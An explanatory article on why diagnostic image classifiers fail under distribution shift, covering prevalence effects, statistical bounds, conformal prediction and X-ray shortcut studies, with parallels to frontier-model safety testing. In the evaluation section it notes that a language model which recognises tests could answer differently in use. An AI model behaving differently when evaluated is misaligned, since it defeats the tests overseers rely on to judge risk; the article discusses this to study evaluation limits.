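# What medical imaging failures imply for trusting AI evaluations under distribution shift

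## How diagnostic image classifiers are tested, and what distribution shift is

An AI classifier that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer did well on images from the kinds of camera its developers had used. In *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024) ran it on pictures from a new phone. It labeled none of them "normal", although more than a third were.

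Diagnostic image classifiers are programs that take a medical image, such as a retinal photograph or a chest X-ray, and return a judgement about disease. Most current ones use deep learning, which adjusts up to millions of numbers, called parameters, to fit a large set of examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on.

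### From image to decision

To build a classifier, developers collect images that already have an answer, called a label. For cervical precancer, the most dependable label is a laboratory's reading of a tissue sample. Doctors rarely take tissue from women who look well, so for a healthy cervix, *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening* (Desai, Befano and colleagues, 2021) recommends relying on a negative test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind these cancers. The classifier computes a score for each image, and the training procedure compares the score with the label and adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, the classifier approximates the probability of a label Y given an image X, written P(Y|X) in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020).

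A classifier's score can be a loose approximation of the probability of disease. A score of 0.9 for "precancer" looks like a 90% chance of precancer, but Desai and colleagues warn that raw scores are not risks. Someone has to check that about ninety of every hundred women with that score have precancer, and a match at one clinic may not hold at another.

A clinic also needs a yes or a no, so developers choose an operating threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, list an earlier American test in which the same retinal classifier had 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity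 at one threshold, and 97.5% and 93.4% at another. Which pair is better depends on how much harm a missed patient does compared with a needless referral. Some researchers use a formula instead of making that judgement. A Zambian study of cervical images, *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images*, used the threshold that maximises Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which gave 85% sensitivity and 86% specificity. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of either, which few clinicians would do.

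Because thresholds are a matter of choice, researchers often report a measure that doesn't depend on them. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a diseased case scores higher than a healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking; the Zambian classifier had an AUC of 0.91. The AUC cannot show when a threshold has gone wrong, because it is calculated without one. If a new camera with a warmer colour balance raised every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but many healthy patients would score above the old threshold and specificity would fall sharply.

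None of these figures answers the patient's own question, which is how likely disease is after a positive result. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, and it depends on prevalence, the frequency of the disease among the people tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

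Brant and colleagues measured 97% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe diabetic eye disease at a prevalence of 3.7%. A test with the same sensitivity and specificity could be given to 10,000 people in two different places.

| | Prevalence 3.7% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 370 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 359 | 97 |
| People who are healthy | 9,630 | 9,900 |
| Healthy but flagged | 347 | 356 |
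| Share of flagged people who are ill | about 51% | about 21% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but a positive result means an even chance of illness in the first and roughly a one-in-five chance in the second, where a specialist would see almost four healthy people for every sick one. Differences in prevalence this large are common. Desai and colleagues put the prevalence of cervical precancer at about 1% in general screening and above 5% among women who have already tested positive for HPV. A clinic that cannot afford the HPV test and photographs everyone instead therefore faces a larger difference in prevalence than the one in the table.

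### Tests on the same source and tests elsewhere

Developers estimate all these figures on images that were not used in training. They usually split the labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the program's parameters, and the second set to monitor training and choose between versions of the program. The second set is called the "validation set" in machine learning, a term that confuses clinicians. Because developers choose versions that do well on this set, its results overstate performance. They do not use the third set, the test set, until the end. Desai and colleagues give an example from their own group, a cervical classifier with an AUC of 0.94 on the validation set and 0.86 on unused images from the same study. The cameras, clinics and population had not changed. The difference is due to overfitting, in which a program learns patterns that are accidental to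 the images used to develop it.

An in-distribution evaluation tests a classifier on held-out cases from the same source as its training data. It guards only against overfitting to particular images. If every image in the source came from one type of camera, so did every test image, and the test can't reveal failures on other types. External validation tests the classifier on cases from a site, device or population not used in development. The review *Machine learning for medical imaging* describes in-distribution evaluation as common practice in machine-learning studies and argues that test data should match the patients the system is meant for.

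Even when test images come from one source, the choice of cases strongly affects the results. A cervical image classifier easily separates textbook precancers from clearly healthy cervices, but its scores spread and overlap once Desai and colleagues add equivocal images with inflammation or minor changes, which are common in ordinary clinics. A developer could leave these images out without intending to mislead, because experts disagree about how to label them.

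When a manufacturer or regulator declares a diagnostic program safe, they are claiming that its benefits outweigh the harm from its errors. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) point out in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* that this claim depends on the performance measured in the validation setting. If the program performs worse in the clinic, the total harm may exceed the level anyone agreed to.

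### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of images (X) and labels (Y) factors in two ways: P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y). Each standard kind of shift changes one factor in a pair and leaves the other unchanged, so what a clinic can still rely on depends on the kind of shift.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the probability of disease given an input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Common examples are a new camera and, in pathology, a new stain, the dye that colours tissue on a slide. These changes can cause errors because the classifier only approximates P(Y|X). The approximation is fitted where training images were plentiful, and nothing constrains it on images unlike those. Covariate shift can also do harm without any unfamiliar images. Koch and colleagues trained a retinal classifier whose overall sensitivity for disease that needs referral was 0.66,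 with a range from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. The lowest figure is uncertain because it comes from a group with only about 1% of the images. A hospital whose patients come mostly from one group would get close to that group's sensitivity, not the overall 0.66.

Researchers disagree about whether a new camera counts as covariate shift. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats a change of device as a subcategory of it. Castro and colleagues prefer a separate term, acquisition shift, because an image is an imperfect measurement of the anatomy and a new scanner alters the measurement. The distinction matters in practice. If a cheap lens blurs small lesions until they are invisible, a clean-looking image is weaker evidence that disease is absent, so P(Y|X) has changed. Most authors keep the broader usage, but its assumption that P(Y|X)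 stays the same is worth checking for each device.

Label shift is a change in the frequency of disease, P(Y), while diseased and healthy cases look the same as before. A hospital that starts to receive referrals from smaller clinics will see more disease. Sensitivity depends only on how diseased cases look, and specificity only on how healthy ones look, so pure label shift changes neither. It does change the predictive value, as the table shows. If the new prevalence is known, a predicted risk is easy to correct by multiplying the odds of disease by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. When prevalence falls from 3.7% to 1%, that ratio is about 0.26, and a 51% risk becomes 21%. Pure label shift is rare, though. Referred patients, for example, also tend to have more advanced disease, which looks different.

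Different kinds of distribution shift can occur together, as they did at a Vietnamese hospital. According to *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, the system's F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value weighted towards the lower of the two, fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at the hospital. Abnormal films made up 48.4% of the training data but 27.9% of the hospital's cases. The hospital also used only one of the two X-ray technologies in the training data, and many of the missed cases were rib or collarbone fractures, which were very rare in training. If the first test had the same share of abnormal films as the training data, and its sensitivity and predictive value were equal, the lower prevalence alone would reduce F1 to about 0.74. That would account for about half the drop, even if the classifier were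 just as good at telling normal films from abnormal ones. The other half would need a different explanation and remedy. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), corrections that work for a change of scanner fail when prevalence has changed.

In concept shift, the probability of disease given the same input changes. This can happen because a new disease appears. The review *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* notes that certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray that were once labelled bacterial pneumonia might, after 2020, be labelled COVID-19. It can also happen when only the diagnostic standard changes. Pathologists grade abnormal growth in the cervix, and the middle grade, CIN2, is notoriously hard to identify. The Zambian study counts CIN2 as a lesion to detect.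 Ahmed and colleagues count it as precancer at most of their sites only if the woman also has a high-risk type of HPV, and as indeterminate otherwise. The same photograph could therefore have two correct labels, and a classifier that matches one standard would make errors under the other. Detecting this kind of change requires new labels made under the new standard, not just new images.

### Why low-resource clinics combine them

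The case for point-of-care screening, where a health worker takes a picture and gets an answer on the spot, is strongest in places with few doctors. According to figures that Ahmed and colleagues cite, about 90% of the 300,000 annual deaths from cervical cancer occur in low-resource settings. These settings also differ in nearly every respect from the conditions in which the classifiers are developed.

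The devices are cheap and varied, and people use them in different ways. In wealthy countries, trained staff photograph the retina with a table-mounted camera after drops have widened the pupil. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes minimally trained field workers in poorer countries holding a portable camera up to an undilated eye, a method that reportedly cuts the proportion of gradable images by about 20%. An image is ungradable if a system or a human grader judges it too poor to diagnose. A classifier that doesn't check for ungradable images returns an answer for them anyway. Desai and colleagues show a cervical program giving a "negative" for a picture that was not of a cervix.

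The patients also differ. HIV raises the risk of cervical cancer about sixfold and makes precancerous lesions more severe, so disease is more frequent and looks different where HIV is common. Genital schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection widespread in sub-Saharan Africa, can look like precancer in a photograph. Where no laboratory can examine tissue samples, the local diagnosis may rest on a nurse's visual inspection, so the diagnostic standard changes too.

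The shortage of specialists makes the combination dangerous. In a well-staffed hospital, a patient whom the software wrongly clears may still see a doctor who notices the error. In a village clinic, that patient may not be examined again for years. Without follow-up exams of cleared patients, nobody collects the labels that would show that the software's sensitivity had fallen. In 2021, Desai and colleagues advised that such programs should assist health workers' own inspection until more evidence was available, and noted that some products were already on sale without much evidence.

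### Frontier models and their tests before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the language models behind Claude and ChatGPT. Exact definitions vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers whole systems as well as models, and includes those within a year of the state of the art on a broad suite of general tests.

Developers, and sometimes outside groups, examine these models before release. Each pre-deployment evaluation measures either what a model can do or how it tends to behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these capabilities and propensities.

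Tests of a model's abilities more closely resemble a diagnostic test set, since they consist largely of tasks with a checkable outcome, such as finding and exploiting a security flaw or guiding a novice through laboratory work that could lead to a weapon. As with diagnostic classifiers, a threshold turns the measurement into a decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra states that the model reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response.

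Behavioral tests put the model in constructed situations and record whether it deceives, flatters or takes an unsafe action. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 lists honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and safety when the model uses software tools, among many other areas. No laboratory result settles what counts as a failure in these tests, so their designers have to decide that as well as write the cases.

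A language model under test is also less fixed than a retinal classifier. Anthropic released one model in September 2026 under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards on the first, so a result for one may not hold for the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluation reports document the exact configuration, the environment and the assumptions that connect observed behaviour to risk. It also argues that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour, because the worst conduct testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that exists.

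A clinic director who reads that a classifier had 97% sensitivity at another hospital is in a similar position to an official who reads that a model behaved well in its maker's tests. Both need to know what they can infer about one setting from a good score in another. They can infer very little without assumptions about how the settings differ. Castro and colleagues note that if the two settings may differ in any way, performance in the second can be arbitrarily poor. The useful questions are which assumptions would be enough to justify the inference, and whether anyone can check them.

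## What a test on one population can prove about another

A classifier that makes no errors on 3,000 test cases could still have a true failure rate above zero, because one that rarely fails can pass by luck. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 cases. A classifier with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without an error, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%.

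Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests of language models, where 520 prompts without a harmful answer give an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. Such a result is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. A model that gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts would pass the 520-prompt test only 0.5% of the time, but at a rate of 0.1% it would pass 59% of the time. If the true rate were one in 100,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers even in 100,000 prompts.

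The n in the rule counts only the cases that could have shown the failure, so for missed disease it is the number of patients who have the disease. At the 3.7% prevalence that Brant and colleagues found for severe diabetic eye disease, 3,000 patients include about 111 who are ill. A classifier that caught all 111 could still miss up to 2.7% of people with the disease. At a prevalence of 1%, there are only about 30 ill patients, and the upper bound rises to about 10%.

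The cases must also be independent, which several photographs of one patient or 25 rewordings of one prompt are not. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster of related cases and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur finds this problem in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts drew an answer worse than a standard refusal. From that result, the share of such prompts can be estimated at 0.33% to 3.09%. Users are affected by the share of bad answers, which can't be estimated because the report doesn't give the number of bad answers among the 1,640 sampled.

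### From the tested rate to the rate in use

All of these bounds apply to the population that the testers sampled. Carrying them to another population takes one more number. Sort the cases into types, and let p(x) be the frequency of type x in the test population, q(x) its frequency in use, and f(x) the chance that the classifier fails on it. Let W be the largest value of q(x)/p(x) for any type. Then:

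failure rate in use = Σ q(x) f(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] × p(x) f(x) ≤ W × Σ p(x) f(x) = W × failure rate in the test population

If no type of case is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, W is 10, and 3,000 clean cases show that the failure rate in use is at most 1%. The tester would need 30,000 clean cases to bring that limit back to 0.1%. The classifier reaches these worst-case limits only if all its failures are on the types whose frequency increased the most. If they are on types that became rarer, it will do better in use than in the test.

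One ethnic group accounted for only about 1% of the retinal images that Koch and colleagues used. For a hospital that served only this group, W would be about 100, and 3,000 test cases without a failure, drawn in the same proportions as those images, would bound the failure rate at 10%. The bound in effect reflects the number of relevant cases in the test, since about 30 of the 3,000 would come from this group, and 3/30 is also 10%.

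This assumes that f(x) is the same in both places. That is doubtful for broad types, such as "adult, table-mounted camera", because the adults in one clinic may have more advanced disease than those in another. Narrower types make the assumption safer but raise W. If an image has a hundred independent features and each is at most 1.1 times as common in the new clinic, some combination of them could be 1.1^100 (nearly 14,000) times as common.

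If a type of case occurs in use but never in the test, W is infinite and there is no bound. This happened with the cervical classifier that labelled no image from a new phone "normal". Its good results on the older cameras put no limit on how badly it could do on the phone's images. A type that is very rare in the test can be almost as bad. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives include hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it always snows. Two cars might never fail on clear roads, while one of them always fails in snow. If snow falls on one test drive in 10,000 and the tester makes 1,000 drives, there is a 90% chance that the tester sees no snow and the two cars' records are identical. Srivastava's theorem implies that any method of using this test to estimate a car's failure rate for that owner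 will be wrong by at least 22 percentage points on average for one of the two cars.

Even when W is infinite, many classifiers may work well on images from a new camera, but the reason to believe they will has to come from something other than the test.

### What unlabelled cases can add

A clinic considering a classifier can usually photograph plenty of its own patients, even if it has no laboratory to diagnose them. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) ask what can be learned about accuracy from such unlabelled images. They assume the clinic knows perfectly the distribution of images and labels at the original hospital, and the distribution of its own images. They state in Proposition 1 that, without further assumptions, accuracy at the clinic is identifiable (only one value fits the data) if and only if this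 knowledge fixes a single P(Y|X) there, the probability of each label given an image.

Suppose that two rules for assigning disease to images both fit everything the clinic knows, but disagree about some images. A classifier that follows one of the rules is perfect if that rule is true and makes errors if the other is. The unlabelled images are the same either way, so the clinic cannot use them to determine the classifier's accuracy. Only an assumption about how the two settings differ can exclude one of the rules. So no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of shift.

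The difficulty arises even with the two most familiar kinds of distribution shift. A classifier might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at its home hospital, where 10% of patients are ill, so it flags 18% of patients there. At a new clinic, where nobody has diagnosed the patients, it flags 34%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Home hospital | New clinic, if label shift | New clinic, if covariate shift |
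|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 300 | 178 |
| Flagged | 180 | 340 | 340 |
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 270 | 170 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 70 | 170 |
| Ill but cleared | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% | 17.8% |

Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If such a classifier flags 34% of patients, prevalence must be 30%, and the error rate is still 10%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that this calculation also works when prevalence changes by different amounts in different patient groups. Under covariate shift, the probability of disease given the image stays the same instead. If the mix of images within the flagged and cleared groups is also unchanged, half of flagged patients and about 1.2% of cleared patients are ill, as in the original population. The error rate is then 0.34 × 50% + 0.66 × 1.2%, or about 17.8%.

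A flagged patient has a 79% chance of being ill under label shift and a 50% chance under covariate shift. The clinic cannot tell which situation is worse, because label shift gives a lower error rate but almost four times as many missed patients. Those missed patients would be a reason to lower the operating threshold, whereas the many more false alarms under covariate shift would be a reason to raise it.

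Studying the whole images, rather than only the share that the classifier flags, may not help. In an example by Garg and colleagues, the home images come from two overlapping groups, one healthy and one diseased, and the new clinic's images come from the same two groups in different proportions. The new images fit both label shift and covariate shift exactly, but the two imply different error rates for every classifier. If the clinic doesn't rule out any kind of shift, including concept shift, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

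A few diagnoses would be far more informative. If the clinic diagnosed thirty flagged patients chosen at random and concluded "label shift" when at least twenty were ill, it would be wrong less than one time in twenty. But this works only because the example allows two possibilities.

### The Ben-David bound

Instead of assuming a particular kind of shift, theorists have tried to measure how far apart two populations are. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, present the best-known result, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. It holds with high probability for every classifier in a chosen family, such as all neural networks of one design:

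error in the new setting ≤ error at home + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

The error at home is the ordinary in-distribution error rate. The divergence measures how different the two sets of images are for classifiers in that family. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of home images and some fraction of new ones, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those fractions for any pair. Developers can estimate it without labels by training a program to tell home images from new ones. The result depends on the family. In one illustration, straight-line classifiers cannot separate two mixed samples, while curved ones separate them fairly well.

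The sampling term accounts for the developer having only m images from each setting. It equals 4√[(2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m], where δ is the accepted risk that the bound is false and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of images that the family could sort correctly under every possible labelling. V is enormous for large neural networks. If V were a million and the developer had 100,000 images from each setting, this term alone would be about 62, which would put the theorem's upper bound on the error rate above 6,200%. Theorists call a bound above 100% vacuous because it holds for any classifier.

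The last term, λ, is the lowest total of home error and new error that any single classifier in the family could achieve, so it is small only if one classifier can work well in both settings. Suppose two clinics see the same images but apply different diagnostic standards to 5% of them. The divergence is zero, but every classifier gets each disputed image wrong at one clinic or the other, so λ is at least 5%. Nobody can calculate λ without labels from the new setting, because it includes the error rate there. Users of the bound have to assume that it is small. Kouw and Loog (2019) conclude in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* that every method of adapting a classifier to new data fails in some setting, because the conditions behind the guarantees have to be assumed.

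Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, examined whether bounds of this type ever give a usable number. They listed 25 bounds and found that none of the original papers had calculated its bound in full. They then calculated four bounds for neural networks on two tasks, under conditions chosen to be favourable.

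One task used handwritten digits and the other used chest X-rays from two public collections, ChestX-ray14 with 112,120 images and CheXpert with 224,316. In the X-ray task, the networks had to recognise films with no abnormal finding. The home population combined CheXpert with a fifth of ChestX-ray14, giving 246,072 labelled images, and the new population was the remaining 89,696 images from ChestX-ray14. ChestX-ray14 supplied about 9% of the home images and all of the new ones, so W was about 11.

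At first all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks. The bound that weights home cases by their frequency in the new setting shows why:

error in the new setting ≤ (1/γ) × weighted home error + W × [KL + ln(1/δ)] / [2γ(1 − γ)m]

Here m is the number of labelled home cases, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user can choose, and KL measures how far training moved the network's parameters from their starting point. Training moves a network a long way from a random start, so KL is large, and W multiplies the penalty by 11. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced KL with a data-dependent prior. They trained the network briefly on part of the home data, used the result as the starting point, and calculated the bound on the rest. Some of the bounds then came close to the true error. The tightest bound used labels from the new setting, which a real clinic would not have, but the weighted bound was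 nearly as tight without them.

A meaningful guarantee for a neural network under distribution shift is possible, but the experiments were run under much easier conditions than a clinic's. Most of them shrank the X-rays to 32 × 32 pixels. The calculation treated the weights as known exactly, and the guarantee covers networks drawn at random near the trained one, not the trained network. Most importantly, the new population's images were already in the home data. A hospital whose scanner is absent from the training data has no such overlap, and Breitholtz and Johansson cite work showing that overlap vanishes in data with many dimensions even when two populations differ only slightly.

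### Estimates that work under an assumption

Importance weighting estimates the error rate in the new setting by weighting each labelled home case according to how common similar cases are there relative to home. For the clinic that flags 34% of patients, a covariate-shift correction gives each flagged home patient a weight of 34/18 and each cleared one 66/82. This raises the estimate from the home rate of 100 errors per thousand to 178. A label-shift correction gives ill patients a weight of 3 and healthy ones 7/9, and the estimate stays at 100. Each calculation is correct if its assumption holds, but choosing between them requires information from outside the data.

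Kouw and Loog use heart patients in Budapest and Long Beach to illustrate the problem. The Long Beach patients differ in age, so a covariate-shift correction would give more weight to Budapest patients of the ages common in Long Beach. This is valid if people of the same age and cholesterol level have the same risk in both cities, but differences in smoking or treatment could make that untrue. The correction also requires enough Budapest patients of those ages. For images, developers must estimate the weights from the data, and small errors in the weights can have large effects on the result.

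Label-shift corrections fail if the new setting contains a condition that the labelled data lack. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) explains that neither the frequency nor the appearance of such a condition is identifiable without further assumptions. Genital schistosomiasis, which can look like cervical precancer, would be an example for a classifier developed where the parasite is unknown. Theorists have also proved identifiability for broader kinds of shift. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) requires, among other things, that every class in the home data also occur in the new setting.

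Other methods estimate the error rate from the classifier's confidence. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, starts with labelled home cases. If the classifier gets 10% of them wrong, the user finds the confidence level that 10% of them fall below. If 25% of the new clinic's images fall below the same level, the estimated error rate there is 25%. On a range of photographic and other benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But ATC assumes that the share of images below that level still matches the error rate. A camera that made the classifier confidently wrong would lower the estimated error while raising the real one. Methods that extrapolate from a correlation between accuracy at home and elsewhere have a similar weakness, since the correlation may not hold in the new setting.

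Conformal prediction lets a program return a set of possible labels when it is unsure, and guarantees a minimum rate at which the set contains the true one. The developer sets aside n labelled cases and scores how badly each true label fits the classifier's output. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the score ranked 0.9 × (n + 1) from the lowest, rounded up. For a new image, the program returns every label that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the new case and the set-aside cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, even if the classifier is poor. Independent cases from one source meet this condition, but a change of camera or population can violate it.

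A valid guarantee of this type can still be useless to patients because it is an average. If 10% of patients are ill, a program that returns only "healthy" for everyone has 90% coverage. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, therefore require the coverage to hold within each class. A program can always meet this requirement by returning every label, but that gives a doctor no information. They prove that labelled data from the home population and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one are not, in general, enough to meet it with useful answers. Two populations can be identical in everything the developer observes and still need different cut-offs, so a rule that is safe in both has to return unnecessary labels in one of them.

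In experiments on classifying objects and human movements, results on the original data were an unreliable guide to results on new data. When a classifier of 65 kinds of object moved from clip art to photographs, prediction sets designed to include the correct label 90% of the time did so 98% of the time on average, but only 19% of the time for the worst class. Setting a separate cut-off for each class, still using the original data, raised the worst class's coverage to 86% but doubled the size of the sets. When a classifier of human movements moved to recordings from another collection, coverage was 50% on average and 0% for the worst class, and separate cut-offs made almost no difference.

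Han and colleagues also calculate how many new labels would solve the problem. For a two-class test with 90% coverage in each class and 95% confidence overall, their formula shows that the program needs at least 42 labelled cases per class before it can do better than returning both labels. At a prevalence of 1%, a clinic would have to diagnose about 4,200 patients to find 42 who are ill.

Several other conformal methods replace new labels with an assumption. One reweights the set-aside cases, which is valid under covariate shift if the weights are known. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, treat the classifier's guesses on new images as labels. Their guarantee requires a limit on how much the appearance of each class has changed, and in their experiments the improved coverage came with larger prediction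 sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that coverage falls by at most a multiple of the distance between the two settings' score distributions. But those scores are computed from the true labels, so measuring the distance directly requires labels from both settings.

### What "certify" can mean

Certifying a classifier means stating a bound on its failure rate and the conditions under which the bound holds. For example, if a classifier has no failures in 3,000 test cases, it could be certified, with 95% confidence, to fail on at most 1% of cases in other clinics. This bound holds in any clinic where no type of case is more than ten times as common as in the test, provided the classifier's failure rate on each type is the same in both places.

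A clinic can check part of this from its own records of its cameras and its patients' ages. Unlabelled images can also reveal that something has changed, but they cannot show that the probability of disease given an image has stayed the same. Breitholtz and Johansson state that covariate shift cannot be verified statistically in their setting, so the clinic needs other evidence for it. Staff can photograph the same patients with the old camera and the new one to see whether the new one hides small lesions. They can also check the clinic's written protocol to see whether its doctors use the same diagnostic standard as the developers. Reliable diagnoses for a random sample of local patients are better still, because the clinic can use them to measure the local failure rate directly, which makes much of the argument about shift unnecessary.

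For language models, the conditions are harder even to state, because there is no agreed list of conversation types and their frequencies. Kaur compared two sets of safety-test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. A model that recognises tests could also answer the same request differently in use, which would break the assumption that f(x) is the same in both places. A developer who reports no harmful answers to 520 prompts has therefore bounded the failure rate only for prompts drawn from the same source. Extending that bound requires separate evidence about users' prompts and about the model's behaviour outside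 tests.

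## Experiments on why models with equal test scores fail differently

Mathematically, a classifier can score well on data like its development data and still fail elsewhere, but this doesn't explain why real classifiers fail. Since 2018, researchers have looked for causes by holding most conditions fixed and changing one, such as the hospital, the camera or the random numbers used in training. Some failures come from shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the development data but not in general. Others come from underspecification, in which many models score equally on the test set but behave differently on other data.

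### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They kept X-rays from a group of Indiana hospitals for external validation. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%).

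| AUC by training source | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals. The AUC measures how often a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, and most such pairs in a pooled test come from different hospitals. If the test films had the same prevalence as the full collections, the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH in about 73% of pairs. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would get all of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

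A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test films and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but removing it would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Another network made no errors in identifying which Mount Sinai department had taken a portable X-ray. The emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines and stored its films with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only afterwards.

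Zech and colleagues tested whether a network that can identify the hospital uses that information to predict pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal prevalence, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% prevalence at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The reverse imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The gain on the pooled test therefore came from the source of the image. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 films there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

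Although the 0.931 was misleading, pooling data was not necessarily a mistake. In the first experiment, the network trained on data from both hospitals also had the highest AUC in Indiana, though again the intervals overlap.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a data set from 408 COVID-19 films, mostly figures from scientific papers, and 112,120 NIH films. They made a second from two Spanish collections that were more alike because both came from the same region. Networks trained on either data set had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out films from the same data set. On the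 other data set, their AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, where chance is 0.5, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. To test the markers' influence, the researchers swapped them between the films of an infected and an uninfected patient. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to about one half. For the infected patient it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the marker was not the network's only evidence. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. In another film, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they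 tended to be in the COVID-19 films, multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, although the predicted probability stayed below 1%. These edits to individual films show that irrelevant features can change the output, but they don't measure the share of patients affected.

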